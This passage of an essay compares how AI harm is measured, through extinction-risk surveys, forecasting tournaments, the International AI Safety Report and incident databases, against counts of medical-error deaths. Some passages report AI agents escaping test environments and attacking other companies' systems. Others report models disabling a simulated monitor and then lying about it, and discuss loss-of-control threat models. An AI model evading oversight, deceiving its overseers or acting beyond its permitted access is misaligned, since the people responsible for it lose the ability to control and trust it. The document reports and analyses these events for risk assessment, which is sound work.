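It is hard to give the statement all the credit, because six days before its release Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and discussed risks that included "existential threats", according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Ritchie and colleagues add that the three men argued that month for a British-led summit, which a House of Lords committee had suggested in 2018. All three then signed the statement, which may partly have been a public version of a case they had already made in private.

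Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, concluded that a sense of crisis, together with the framing of AI as a threat to humanity, had changed the British government's approach to policy. She dates the start of the crisis to the release of new models in late 2022 and early 2023, so her finding is stronger evidence that the framing influenced policy than that the letter or the statement did. The framing also appeared outside Britain. Ulnicane (2024), in *Governance fix?*, examined early work by the G7, the OECD and the British summit and found that officials mostly treated generative AI as a matter of risk management. They said little about what the technology should be for and gave the public a small part in deciding.

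The November summit produced a declaration with 29 signatories, including the United States and China. At about the same time, President Biden ordered US developers to report training runs and safety tests for systems more advanced than any then in existence. This resembles the tracking that the Future of Life Institute had asked for, but ChatGPT had already put AI on governments' agendas, so the resemblance does not prove that the letter influenced the order. Sunak chose "not to rush to regulate". Warnings about an unmeasured danger, endorsed by influential people, were therefore enough to persuade a willing prime minister to hold a summit and set up a testing body, but not to introduce binding rules.

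In 2025 the British government moved away from AI safety, in line with new American priorities, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). The testing institute survived the change. Its work covers social effects as well as chemical, biological and cyber risks, which is some evidence against the view that talk of extinction led government to ignore present harms altogether.

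### Two later appeals

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further with a new statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists signatories as different as Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, but no head of a leading AI laboratory. The total had passed 50,000 by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, and the Future of Life Institute's website now gives 134,015. A poll again accompanied the statement, and in it 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence before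 scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

Development continued. Nine months later, employees of the leading companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, that their employers believed they could be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the aim as being able to slow development if that ever became necessary.

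On the first day the list had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324 a few days later. Andrew Trask used LinkedIn staff counts to estimate the share of each company's employees who had signed: 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind. thezvi quotes these figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and notes that senior staff signed at much higher rates. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, and both companies endorsed the letter.

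The appeal's vague wording won it that support but also drew criticism. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* observed that the signatories did not agree with one another. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction, accused them of "softpedaling". He argued that a bridge would be closed immediately if engineers disagreed this badly about whether it would collapse. thezvi replied that the vagueness was deliberate and that a blunter text would have lost important signatories. The Center for AI Safety had also given up specificity to gain signatories in 2023. Of the four appeals, the heads of leading laboratories signed the one that proposed no specific measure and the one that requested tools nobody had to use yet.

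A week before the employees' letter, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman had signed the extinction-risk statement three years earlier, but OpenAI had not paused training then. In September 2026, lawmakers behind several state laws on advanced AI wrote to the laboratories, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). They urged coordinated efforts to "pace the frontier of AI development", as the employees had. They cited what AI models had already done, which they called "a warning shot to us all".

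## Can a forecast of catastrophe do the work of a count of deaths?

The Center for AI Safety called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but didn't estimate how likely extinction was. Others have tried to estimate the probability, mostly by asking informed people. A few researchers have instead divided a possible disaster into steps and estimated the probability of each one.

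### What machine learning researchers answered

The best-known attempt is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In autumn 2023 the team wrote to some 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Each respondent saw one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

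| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities. Depending on the question's wording, 41% to 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

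The third row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. With groups this large, chance would rarely produce a gap of three percentage points between the means, and the 2022 survey had the same pattern. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Grace and her colleagues used several wordings because they expected such effects.

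The survey's response rate was 15%, and worried researchers might have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts replies in its methods *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that respondents were paid. The best evidence against this bias is that respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Campaigners therefore did not produce the headline figure, although the 85% who did not respond might have answered differently.

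Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the question was framed. A University College London survey shows how much the framing matters. Its researchers asked AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" According to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the answers told "a very different story" from the fixation on existential threat they had seen in the field. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of the 4,260 respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI and only 9% saw more risks. AI Impacts notes that the response rate was 4%. The two surveys are compatible, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about disinformation.

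### Experts against superforecasters

Researchers who build AI may have no particular skill at prediction. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, therefore brought together two kinds of forecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes them as experts in fields relevant to existential risk and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The 169 participants made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade one another, with incentives for both accuracy and good arguments.

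The AI experts and the superforecasters did not converge. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports their median forecasts of the risk from AI. The experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe, which the tournament defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.1%.

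Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 of the tournament's short-range questions, all resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both had underestimated AI progress. That is a reason to distrust slow timelines from 2022, but it doesn't show which group is closer on extinction. Forecasters in a survey about AI in 2025 did better on near-term progress. According to Epoch AI, their median forecast was mostly right on benchmarks related to AI research. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to outdo humans would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes. Many were junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community, so their accuracy about benchmarks doesn't validate their pessimism either.

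### Newer estimates

All these extinction estimates from 2022 and 2023 are now dated, and newer ones have not narrowed the range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, and the median fell in the 40–60% band, about ten times the 2023 researchers' median. AI had advanced in the meantime, but as possible reasons for the higher figures the paper also cites a small change of wording, the use of bands instead of free numbers, and the self-selected audience, which does not represent any wider group.

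In September 2026, a senior Anthropic researcher made national news by putting the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Two months later, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That finding may be more useful to a legislator than a probability, but it shows what researchers want rather than how great the danger is.

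Individual estimates differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01% to 99.9%. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate is 10–20%, Yoshua Bengio's is 20% and Yann LeCun's is below 0.01%. The three shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, so the thousandfold gap between LeCun and the other two is hard to attribute to ignorance of the technology. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with safety concepts were also the least concerned. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read them.

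### Why such a probability is not a rate

The New York study's rate of 3.7% came from hospital records, so a critic could draw another sample and repeat the work. A forecast of a 5% chance of extinction is not based on any cases, and it has no denominator because there is only one humanity and nobody can observe a set of comparable planets.

The survey does have a sampling error, but it concerns opinion. For the first question in the table, the standard error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers:

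23% / √1,321 ≈ 0.6 percentage points

If the researchers who answered resemble those who did not, the average view of the researchers the survey represents is therefore probably within about 1.2 points of 16.2%. Polling more researchers would only give AI Impacts a more precise estimate of what researchers think, whereas the Harvard team could get closer to the true rate of injury by reading more hospital records.

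Wording also has much larger effects here than in any of the medical studies. In the most extreme case, which Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates first saw the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and then gave the risk from AI as "1 in X". Their answers were lower by a factor of nearly a million. AI Impacts replies that this effect has been found only once, and that someone who means 0.0001% would be unlikely to type 5%. That is a good reason to think the researchers believed their answers, but it does not show that the answers are accurate. AI Impacts itself asks readers to treat the numbers as rough estimates.

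Waiting would not settle which forecast is right either. Suppose someone thinks the risk of catastrophe this century is equally likely to be 5% or 0.5%. If the century passes safely, their confidence in the 5% figure should fall only from 50% to 49%, because a safe century was very likely under both figures.

### From a probability to expected deaths

Multiplication can turn a forecast into something that looks like the Institute of Medicine's toll:

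expected deaths a year = probability × people alive / years remaining

The century has 74 years left. We assume that the world population stays at 8 billion and the US population at 340 million, and that the catastrophe kills everyone.

| Chance of extinction by 2100 | Expected deaths a year, world | Expected deaths a year, United States |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.4 million | 230,000 |
| 0.5% | 540,000 | 23,000 |

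Both world totals exceed the Institute's upper figure of 98,000. On this reckoning, extinction ranks above medical error even if the researchers' median is divided by ten. The totals would be far larger if they included the future generations who would never be born.

But the Institute counted only American deaths. In the US column, the 5% chance still gives more than 98,000 expected deaths, while the 0.5% chance gives about half the Institute's lower figure of 44,000, roughly the same as Rodwin's later estimate of 22,165. A chance of about 1% would match the lower figure. The tournament's AI experts put the chance at 3% and its superforecasters at 0.38%, and the two groups were equally accurate. Whether extinction from AI outranks hospital error in expected American deaths therefore depends on which group's forecast is used.

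The calculated death toll persuades few people who doubt the probability, because their doubt applies equally to the result. Someone who shares LeCun's view that the probability is below 0.01% gets fewer than 500 American deaths a year from the same formula. Someone who thinks the 5% is a guess has no more reason to trust the 230,000 just because it is expressed in deaths. The 230,000 is also an average that could not occur in any actual year, because the table assumes that AI kills nobody in most possible futures and everybody in the rest.

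### Building the number from parts

A quantitative risk model is meant to avoid relying on one overall guess. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) treats risk as harm that follows from a sequence of events. The modeller picks a scenario, lists what has to happen between the hazard and the harm, estimates each part and combines the estimates.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to hacking. Its team split attacks into steps with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques. For each scenario, they first used threat intelligence and past cases to estimate the risk with little or no AI, and one expert reviewed each of these baselines. Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how much AI helps the attacker in one scenario, using a Delphi study, in which people give estimates with ranges and revise them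 after seeing the group's answers. Language models produced estimates on a larger scale, and one expert checked them for implausible values. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation drew values from the ranges many times to produce a spread of possible harm instead of a single figure.

A simple case with invented numbers shows how the parts combine. Criminals make 200 attempts a year. An attack has four steps, each of which succeeds half the time, and a successful attack does $2 million of damage:

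200 × 0.5⁴ × $2 million = $25 million a year

If AI raises each step's chance of success from 50% to 60%, the expected damage roughly doubles, to $52 million. An expert who is wrong by ten points at every step can therefore get a final estimate that is wrong by about a factor of two. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent. If one skill decides all four, so that an attacker who passes the first step passes the rest, the expected damage at 50% is $200 million. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) names this dependence as one of the main obstacles, along with missing historical data and the difficulty of testing AI in realistic conditions.

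Much of this approach comes from probabilistic risk assessment in nuclear engineering, where similar problems arise. Nuclear engineers also estimate the chance of an accident that may never have happened at a given plant. They trace whether, if a pipe broke, for example, the reactor would shut down, the emergency pumps would start and the containment would hold. But plants routinely test pumps, valves and backup generators and log the failures. If a type of generator failed to start in 5 of 1,000 tests, engineers can calculate its failure rate from those counts, even though they have no such counts for the meltdown. The estimate can still be badly wrong if failures share a cause. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami disabled backup generators that were supposed to cover for each other.

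Nuclear assessments also rely on judgement. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses experts' estimates successfully and argues that AI modellers must begin the same way. The comparison is only partly fair, because the regulator's experts fill gaps in a body of measurements, while many of the most important inputs to the AI model come from the judgements of nine people.

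Even so, a model of this kind is much easier to criticise than a survey answer. A sceptic can dispute one step, replace its value and see how the result changes. Developers can also use the model to see where an attack usually fails without AI, so they know what to test.

Extinction is much harder to model than hacking, because no past cases provide a baseline and some of the steps that could lead to it have never occurred. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) discusses one such step, in which AI systems make themselves steadily more capable with little human direction. It distinguishes this from AI helping with research, which people have already observed, and describes the stronger process as uncertain. An expert can estimate the probability of that step, but there are no test records to check the estimate against.

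### Should a forecast decide what students learn?

A rule that only counted deaths matter would exclude extinction by definition. Any society able to hold the debate has a count of zero, however great the danger, and after an extinction nobody would be left to change what is taught. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes Jason Matheny, who explains that people neglect such risks because policymakers may not plan far beyond the current administration and no individual sees a benefit from paying to reduce the risk. AI Impacts adds that leaving things as they are also depends on a guess about the future, usually an unstated one. Its survey refuted one such guess, that nobody who works in AI takes extinction seriously.

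The case against using these numbers to set a syllabus is that a required course takes time from something else and obliges sceptical teachers to teach it. They can ask why the choice should depend on a number that changes with the wording, and by a factor of eight with the choice of forecaster. Using expected deaths makes the problem worse, because even a 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion people gives 8 million expected deaths, which exceeds the Institute's upper figure. Anyone who can imagine a way for humanity to end, and get a few experts to call it unlikely but possible, could then demand a place for it in the course.

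Both arguments are sound, but they concern different questions. If much of a profession sincerely puts the chance of extinction at 5%, that is ample reason to investigate, and the profession seems to agree. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. But the question was about research, and someone can want more of it without wanting to change the first-year course. To change a required course, safety advocates have to convince colleagues who think the true figure is close to zero. The Institute of Medicine could show doubters the injured patients and the checklists that might have protected them. A probability of extinction gives safety advocates neither victims nor remedies to show, and they could not use even the hacking model this way without measured inputs, perhaps from sampling how people use AI.

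## Does the International AI Safety Report measure harm or review the evidence for it?

The *International AI Safety Report*, the review of general-purpose AI that governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit, collects figures from other people's research and does not measure harm itself. Only a few of those figures are rates of harm that has already happened.

More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition under Yoshua Bengio, who has final responsibility for it. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A full draft then went to the panel of government nominees, to senior advisers and to reviewers from companies and civil society, and the writers decided which comments to accept. Bengio and colleagues describe the panel's role as technical feedback only. The 29 countries that nominated panel members included China but not the United States, although US developers produced nearly two-thirds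 of the notable AI models of 2024. Many researchers at American universities took part as individuals.

The first edition appeared in January 2025. By October AI had changed enough for Bengio to issue an update, which he called a "timely, evidence-based snapshot" in AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. A month later, Bengio (2025) and 68 co-authors reviewed safeguards and risk management in a second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The second full edition followed in February 2026 and runs to 220 pages, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. In November, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cited the second edition alongside a newer document from a United Nations scientific panel. Bengio co-chairs that panel with Maria Ressa, and it released its preliminary findings on 1 July, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel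 releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

### The figures of harm

Many of the most striking percentages in the 2026 edition measure what AI systems can do. One AI system found 77% of the weaknesses that competition organisers had planted in real software. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. Listeners in one study mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. These results are good reasons to expect harm, but none of them measures how many people have been harmed.

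For each of the eight risks that Bengio and colleagues cover, the table gives the figures that come closest to measuring harm. The last risk, to people's autonomy, has two rows.

| Risk | Closest figure to a measure of harm | Source | Denominator | Did AI cause the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake content and crime | 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without consent | Survey in 10 countries | More than 16,000 respondents | Yes, by their own account |
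| Manipulation | About 1% of content flagged as misleading on social media was AI-generated | Platform content | Flagged content | Unknown; the figure does not show whether anyone believed it |
| Cyberattacks | Ransomware attacks on industrial organisations rose 87% in a year | Threat-intelligence report | None | Unknown; other factors probably mattered more |
| Biological and chemical weapons | None | Tests of knowledge and harmless stand-in tasks | None | No harm recorded |
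| Unreliable answers | 19% of medical questions drew potentially harmful answers | One study of AI models | Questions asked | Potential harm only |
| Loss of control | None | Laboratory experiments | None | No harm recorded |
| Jobs | Writers' monthly earnings fell 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release | Study of one freelance platform | Writers on the platform | Probably, judging by the timing |
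| Autonomy: skills | Clinicians became 6% worse at finding tumours unaided after three months of AI help | One clinical study | Clinicians in the study | Probably, but from a before-and-after comparison |
| Autonomy: mental health | 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis, mania or a similar crisis | OpenAI | About 700 million weekly users | Unknown |

Most of these figures have a denominator, but often the wrong one for measuring harm. The 19%, for example, is a share of questions. To learn how many patients AI has injured, researchers would also need to know how many people asked such questions, how many followed the bad advice and how many of those came to harm that they would otherwise have avoided. The study doesn't show how often a potentially harmful answer leads to an injury. Suppose that people ask a million medical questions and get 190,000 potentially harmful answers.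 If one in a hundred of those answers leads to an injury, 1,900 people are hurt, compared with 19 if one in ten thousand does.

The evidence on jobs is mixed. On freelance platforms, demand for writing and translation fell after ChatGPT appeared, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on overall employment, although other studies found fewer jobs for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. On this evidence, a national count of jobs lost to AI would have been close to zero.

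### What the writers could not estimate

Bengio and colleagues conclude that, for most risks, there is limited systematic data on how common and severe the harms are.

People and institutions hit by AI-enabled fraud often don't report it because they are embarrassed or fear further harm, so most evidence about fake content comes from incident databases. Cyberattacks are hard to attribute to AI. Criminals and state-backed groups certainly use it, but a rise in recorded attacks could come from AI, better detection or something unrelated.

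The most direct way to test whether AI helps people make weapons is an "uplift study", in which some people attempt a task with AI and others with only the internet. Running one on a real biological weapon could break national security law or an international treaty, so researchers use safe substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and have to guess how well the results carry over. Early uplift studies found little or no effect. A more recent one found that AI without safeguards helped substantially, but larger studies have yet to confirm this.

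There are no cases of loss of control to count. Bengio and colleagues write that some experts consider it implausible and others think it could end in human extinction, and they give no probability of their own. They describe laboratory experiments in which models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Bengio told Transformer that several concerns "were only theoretical until this year". The experiments support him by showing that models can behave this way, but researchers had often set up the conditions to provoke it. The results therefore leave open how often it would happen in ordinary use, just as finding on a test bench that an infusion pump can let its drug flow freely leaves open how often the fault occurs on a ward.

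Some of these gaps are easier to close than others. A survey cannot measure the harm from a catastrophe that has not occurred. But criminologists have long measured unreported burglary by asking random households whether they have been burgled, and they could ask about cloned voices in the same way. The survey of intimate images shows that this method works for a harm that victims find at least as hard to talk about.

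### Beside the Institute of Medicine's committee

Neither group was completely independent. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Quebec research institute where Bengio works, provide the AI report's secretariat, and the British government holds the copyright, but the writers had full discretion over the text. A sceptic has better reason to ask whether the writers had a stake in finding danger. Bengio had signed the extinction-risk statement, and some of the writers work for organisations whose business is AI risk, such as Apollo Research and SaferAI. A sceptic could have asked the same about Lucian Leape in 1999 because of his own research.

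Bengio's group also included people who had publicly disagreed with him. Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, had called the pause letter misleading in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers. This range of interests gives the finding that present safeguards are insufficient more weight than it would have from campaigners alone, but it probably also made the text more cautious.

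Both groups relied on studies by others. The Institute's committee extrapolated from them to a national death toll, while Bengio's team usually reports the original figures without extrapolating, along with their sample sizes and weaknesses. Harold Sox could not have accused Bengio's team of publishing an inflammatory number without showing how they got it. But they also gave journalists nothing as easy to remember as 98,000 deaths. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for the new edition, instead reported that an AI agent had finished in the top 5% of teams in a cybersecurity competition.

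The two reports differ most in their recommendations. The committee behind *To Err Is Human* set a target in 1999 and told Congress and the professional societies what to do. The *International AI Safety Report* ends its chapters on each risk with "challenges for policymakers", which describe the trade-offs without recommending a response, so that governments with different values can agree on the science and still act as they see fit. That is sensible for a document that has to be usable in both Beijing and Brussels. The report does make a recommendation at least once. Its section on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, states that developers "should not release models without evaluating risks".

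Recommendations would have been hard to support anyway, because there is little evidence about what works. In one experiment, warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that people recognised from 10.7% to only 21.6%. The number of companies with a written framework for managing serious risks more than doubled in 2025, but according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, nobody yet knows how well the frameworks work. The 1999 committee could point to anesthesia, where deaths had fallen steeply, but the AI report has no comparable example. Where its chapter on resilience covers education, it discusses media literacy and public awareness but not the training of the engineers who build the systems.

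### Could the writers have produced a headline number?

They nearly did. OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of an acute mental health crisis is too small a percentage to alarm many people, so Bengio and colleagues converted it:

700 million weekly users × 0.07% = 490,000 people

The Institute's committee had also multiplied a rate from one source by a population from another. The 490,000 is exactly five times the committee's upper figure, and it appears in brackets halfway through a paragraph on chatbots and mental health.

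Bengio and colleagues were right not to put the 490,000 figure on the cover. Some people develop psychosis or mania whether or not they use a chatbot, and the figure includes all of those who use ChatGPT. Finding the number of cases that chatbots cause requires the rate among similar people who do not use them. If that rate were 0.06%, the excess would be 0.01%, or 70,000 people, and if it were 0.07%, there would be no excess. Clement McDonald's team had made the same objection to the hospital death toll, and it is stronger here because the New York physicians had at least judged the cause of each injury. Bengio and colleagues write that there is no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem, and they cite studies suggesting that people who are already vulnerable use AI more heavily. The figure is also weekly, so multiplying it by 52 would count many of the same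 people repeatedly.

The survey of intimate images would have made a much better headline. The harm is easy to attribute, since the images would not exist without the software that generated them. The sample is also large enough: about 350 of the 16,000 respondents reported being victims, whereas the Institute's estimate of 98,000 deaths was based on some 180. If the respondents were a random sample, the margin of error on the 2.2% would be only about 0.2 percentage points. People could also remember a figure like one in 45. In a country with 50 million people of the ages surveyed, that rate would mean 1.1 million victims.

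Critics would quickly have found weaknesses in the 2.2% figure. It does not indicate when the images were made, so it is not an annual rate and cannot show whether the problem is growing. It also misses victims who never learn that the images exist. Mistaken reports could matter more because the harm is rare: if 1% of the people who had never been victims ticked the wrong box or misunderstood the question, they would make up nearly half of the 2.2%. A second survey with follow-up questions could settle this at modest cost.

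Developers can also reduce this harm by removing sexual images from an image generator's training data, which Bengio and colleagues describe as an increasingly effective barrier. This does not stop people from using older tools or tools built with less care, and filtering an enormous dataset is expensive and error-prone. Still, an instructor could teach it as a machine learning technique and set it as an exercise.

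The harms of AI are too different to add up to a single toll. They include classmates passing around a fake nude picture of a woman, a translator losing clients and a doctor losing some skill at finding tumours. The Institute's committee avoided this problem by counting deaths. Bengio's team could have drawn a credible headline about one harm from the studies it cites, but it would have had to choose that harm over seven other risks in its mandate.

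### Objections to its scope and evidence

The 2026 edition leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition covered, and concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise from the most capable systems. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope because a careful review is most useful where understanding is most limited, and because other groups, including the UN panel, cover the broader concerns.

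The *Stochastic Parrots* researchers had complained that the pause letter neglected harms that were already real. That complaint applies less strongly to the Safety Report, which gives full treatment to fake pornography, fraud and dangerous medical advice. But its narrower scope leaves out some harms that are easier to measure. Discrimination in hiring or lending, for example, leaves applications and decisions that investigators can compare, much as the Harvard team compared hospital charts. The writers chose the subjects with the greatest uncertainty, for which a rate is hardest to find. Dividing the work with the UN panel is reasonable, and the panel's preliminary findings cover human rights, democracy and child safety, according to Xinhua. But the panel published them five months after the edition that deferred to it.

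A second weakness is that the report depends on AI companies for much of its evidence. OpenAI supplied the figures on users in crisis, and developers' own security teams supplied much of the evidence on hacking, including one company's estimate that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of an intrusion. Outside researchers generally can't reread the conversations from which OpenAI derived its 0.07%, whereas the Harvard team's physicians could read a hospital record and disagree with the doctor who wrote it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which careful reviewing of the literature can't fix, and explain that companies keep such information private for commercial reasons, some of them legitimate.

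The evidence also dates quickly. The International AI Safety Report covers work published before December 2025, and on that basis states that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real cyberattack from start to finish. On 23 September 2026 Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI agents from leading companies had escaped containment and "autonomously launched coordinated cyberattacks" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). He called the threat unprecedented and, speaking for himself, urged the Council to act, though he had recommended nothing as chair of the report.

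The International AI Safety Report calls this difficulty the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. In July, Xinhua reported, the UN panel also warned that governments might get clear evidence only after their chance to act had passed.

This is a strong argument for loss of control, because the evidence that would convince everyone might be the disaster itself. It is a much weaker excuse for not knowing how many people have lost money to a cloned voice, because those losses have already happened and researchers can ask the victims. The Harvard study cost $4.7 million, and a government could commission a survey to produce a comparable estimate for AI fraud without first settling disagreements about the future of AI.

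## What do counts of AI incidents measure?

Most of the evidence on fake content in the *International AI Safety Report* came from incident databases, collections of reported AI harms or failures. The two best known are the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Both draw mainly on news stories, so their totals depend on what journalists cover as well as on how much harm AI does.

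### How the two databases find their cases

The AI Incident Database receives links from volunteers, mostly to news articles, and human editors decide which of them describe an incident. The editors' guide defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, so an allegation is enough. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that by spring 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors, and its editors had recorded 1,460 incidents.

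The database lists 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. These figures come from Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, as reported by RockCyber, a security blog. They are provisional because the database keeps adding cases to past years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes. For example, the 148 incidents that editors added between May and July 2026 include an arrest from 2021.

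The count also depends on what an editor decides to look into. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) explains that reports of faked videos around Kosovo's election led Atherton to search the local press for earlier cases that foreign media had missed. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

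Each incident adds one to the total, however severe it is. The same batch includes both a deadly strike on an Iranian primary school, in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part, and a graduation ceremony at which an AI name-reader skipped some graduates.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which sorts the database's entries by type, classes 51% as intentionally caused, and fraud is a large category. The 1999 committee was concerned with mistakes by people trying to help their patients. A total that mixes mistakes with crimes gives an engineer little idea of how many cases better design would have prevented.

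The OECD's monitor relies on software instead of volunteers. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. An incident is an event that has led to harm, and a hazard is one that plausibly could. In spring 2026, Mengesha's team found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor. By mid-September, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards combined.

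The OECD's "hazard" is much broader than a near miss, which is a failure that could have caused harm but did not. Many hazards are simply warnings. Two entries dated 12 September 2026 appear to record the same call by the heads of AI companies to slow development, and a third, dated the next day, records a television interview in which one of them described the danger. People who campaign for AI safety can therefore raise the hazard count by giving interviews. The method is also prone to double counting, because the software gathers articles about an event for only four days. Later coverage, such as a report on a lawsuit, will probably become a separate entry.

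### Why a rising total is hard to interpret

*To Err Is Human* warns that reports of this kind are useful for learning what types of error occur but not how often they occur, because the population at risk "is generally unknown". The Institute of Medicine committee described a scheme in which 324 Australian general practitioners voluntarily reported 805 incidents, 76% of them preventable. Unless we know how many patients those doctors saw, we can't tell whether 805 is a high number.

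The 362 AI incidents of 2025 have the same defect. Mengesha and colleagues separate three things that affect any such count:

reported incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms that reach the database

Between 2024 and 2025 the count of incidents rose by 55%. If people used AI twice as much and the press covered the same share of harms, then harm per use fell by 22%. If use and harm per use both stayed the same, the press or the editors caught 55% more of the cases. The increase is equally consistent with AI becoming more dangerous.

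Even in a hospital, where staff are supposed to report incidents, the share that reaches a database can be very small. In one study the 1999 committee cited, staff had filed reports for only three of 54 patients harmed by a drug. If they had filed reports for six, the hospital's count would have doubled with no change in the number of injuries.

The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, although they seem to be getting more media attention. Neither trend is good evidence of whether AI is becoming safer. The share can fall because every product launch adds to the total amount of AI news.

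Mengesha and colleagues also tried to measure one harm properly. They estimated how many conversations there were in which a US user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. The table compares the database entries they found with these estimates.

| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
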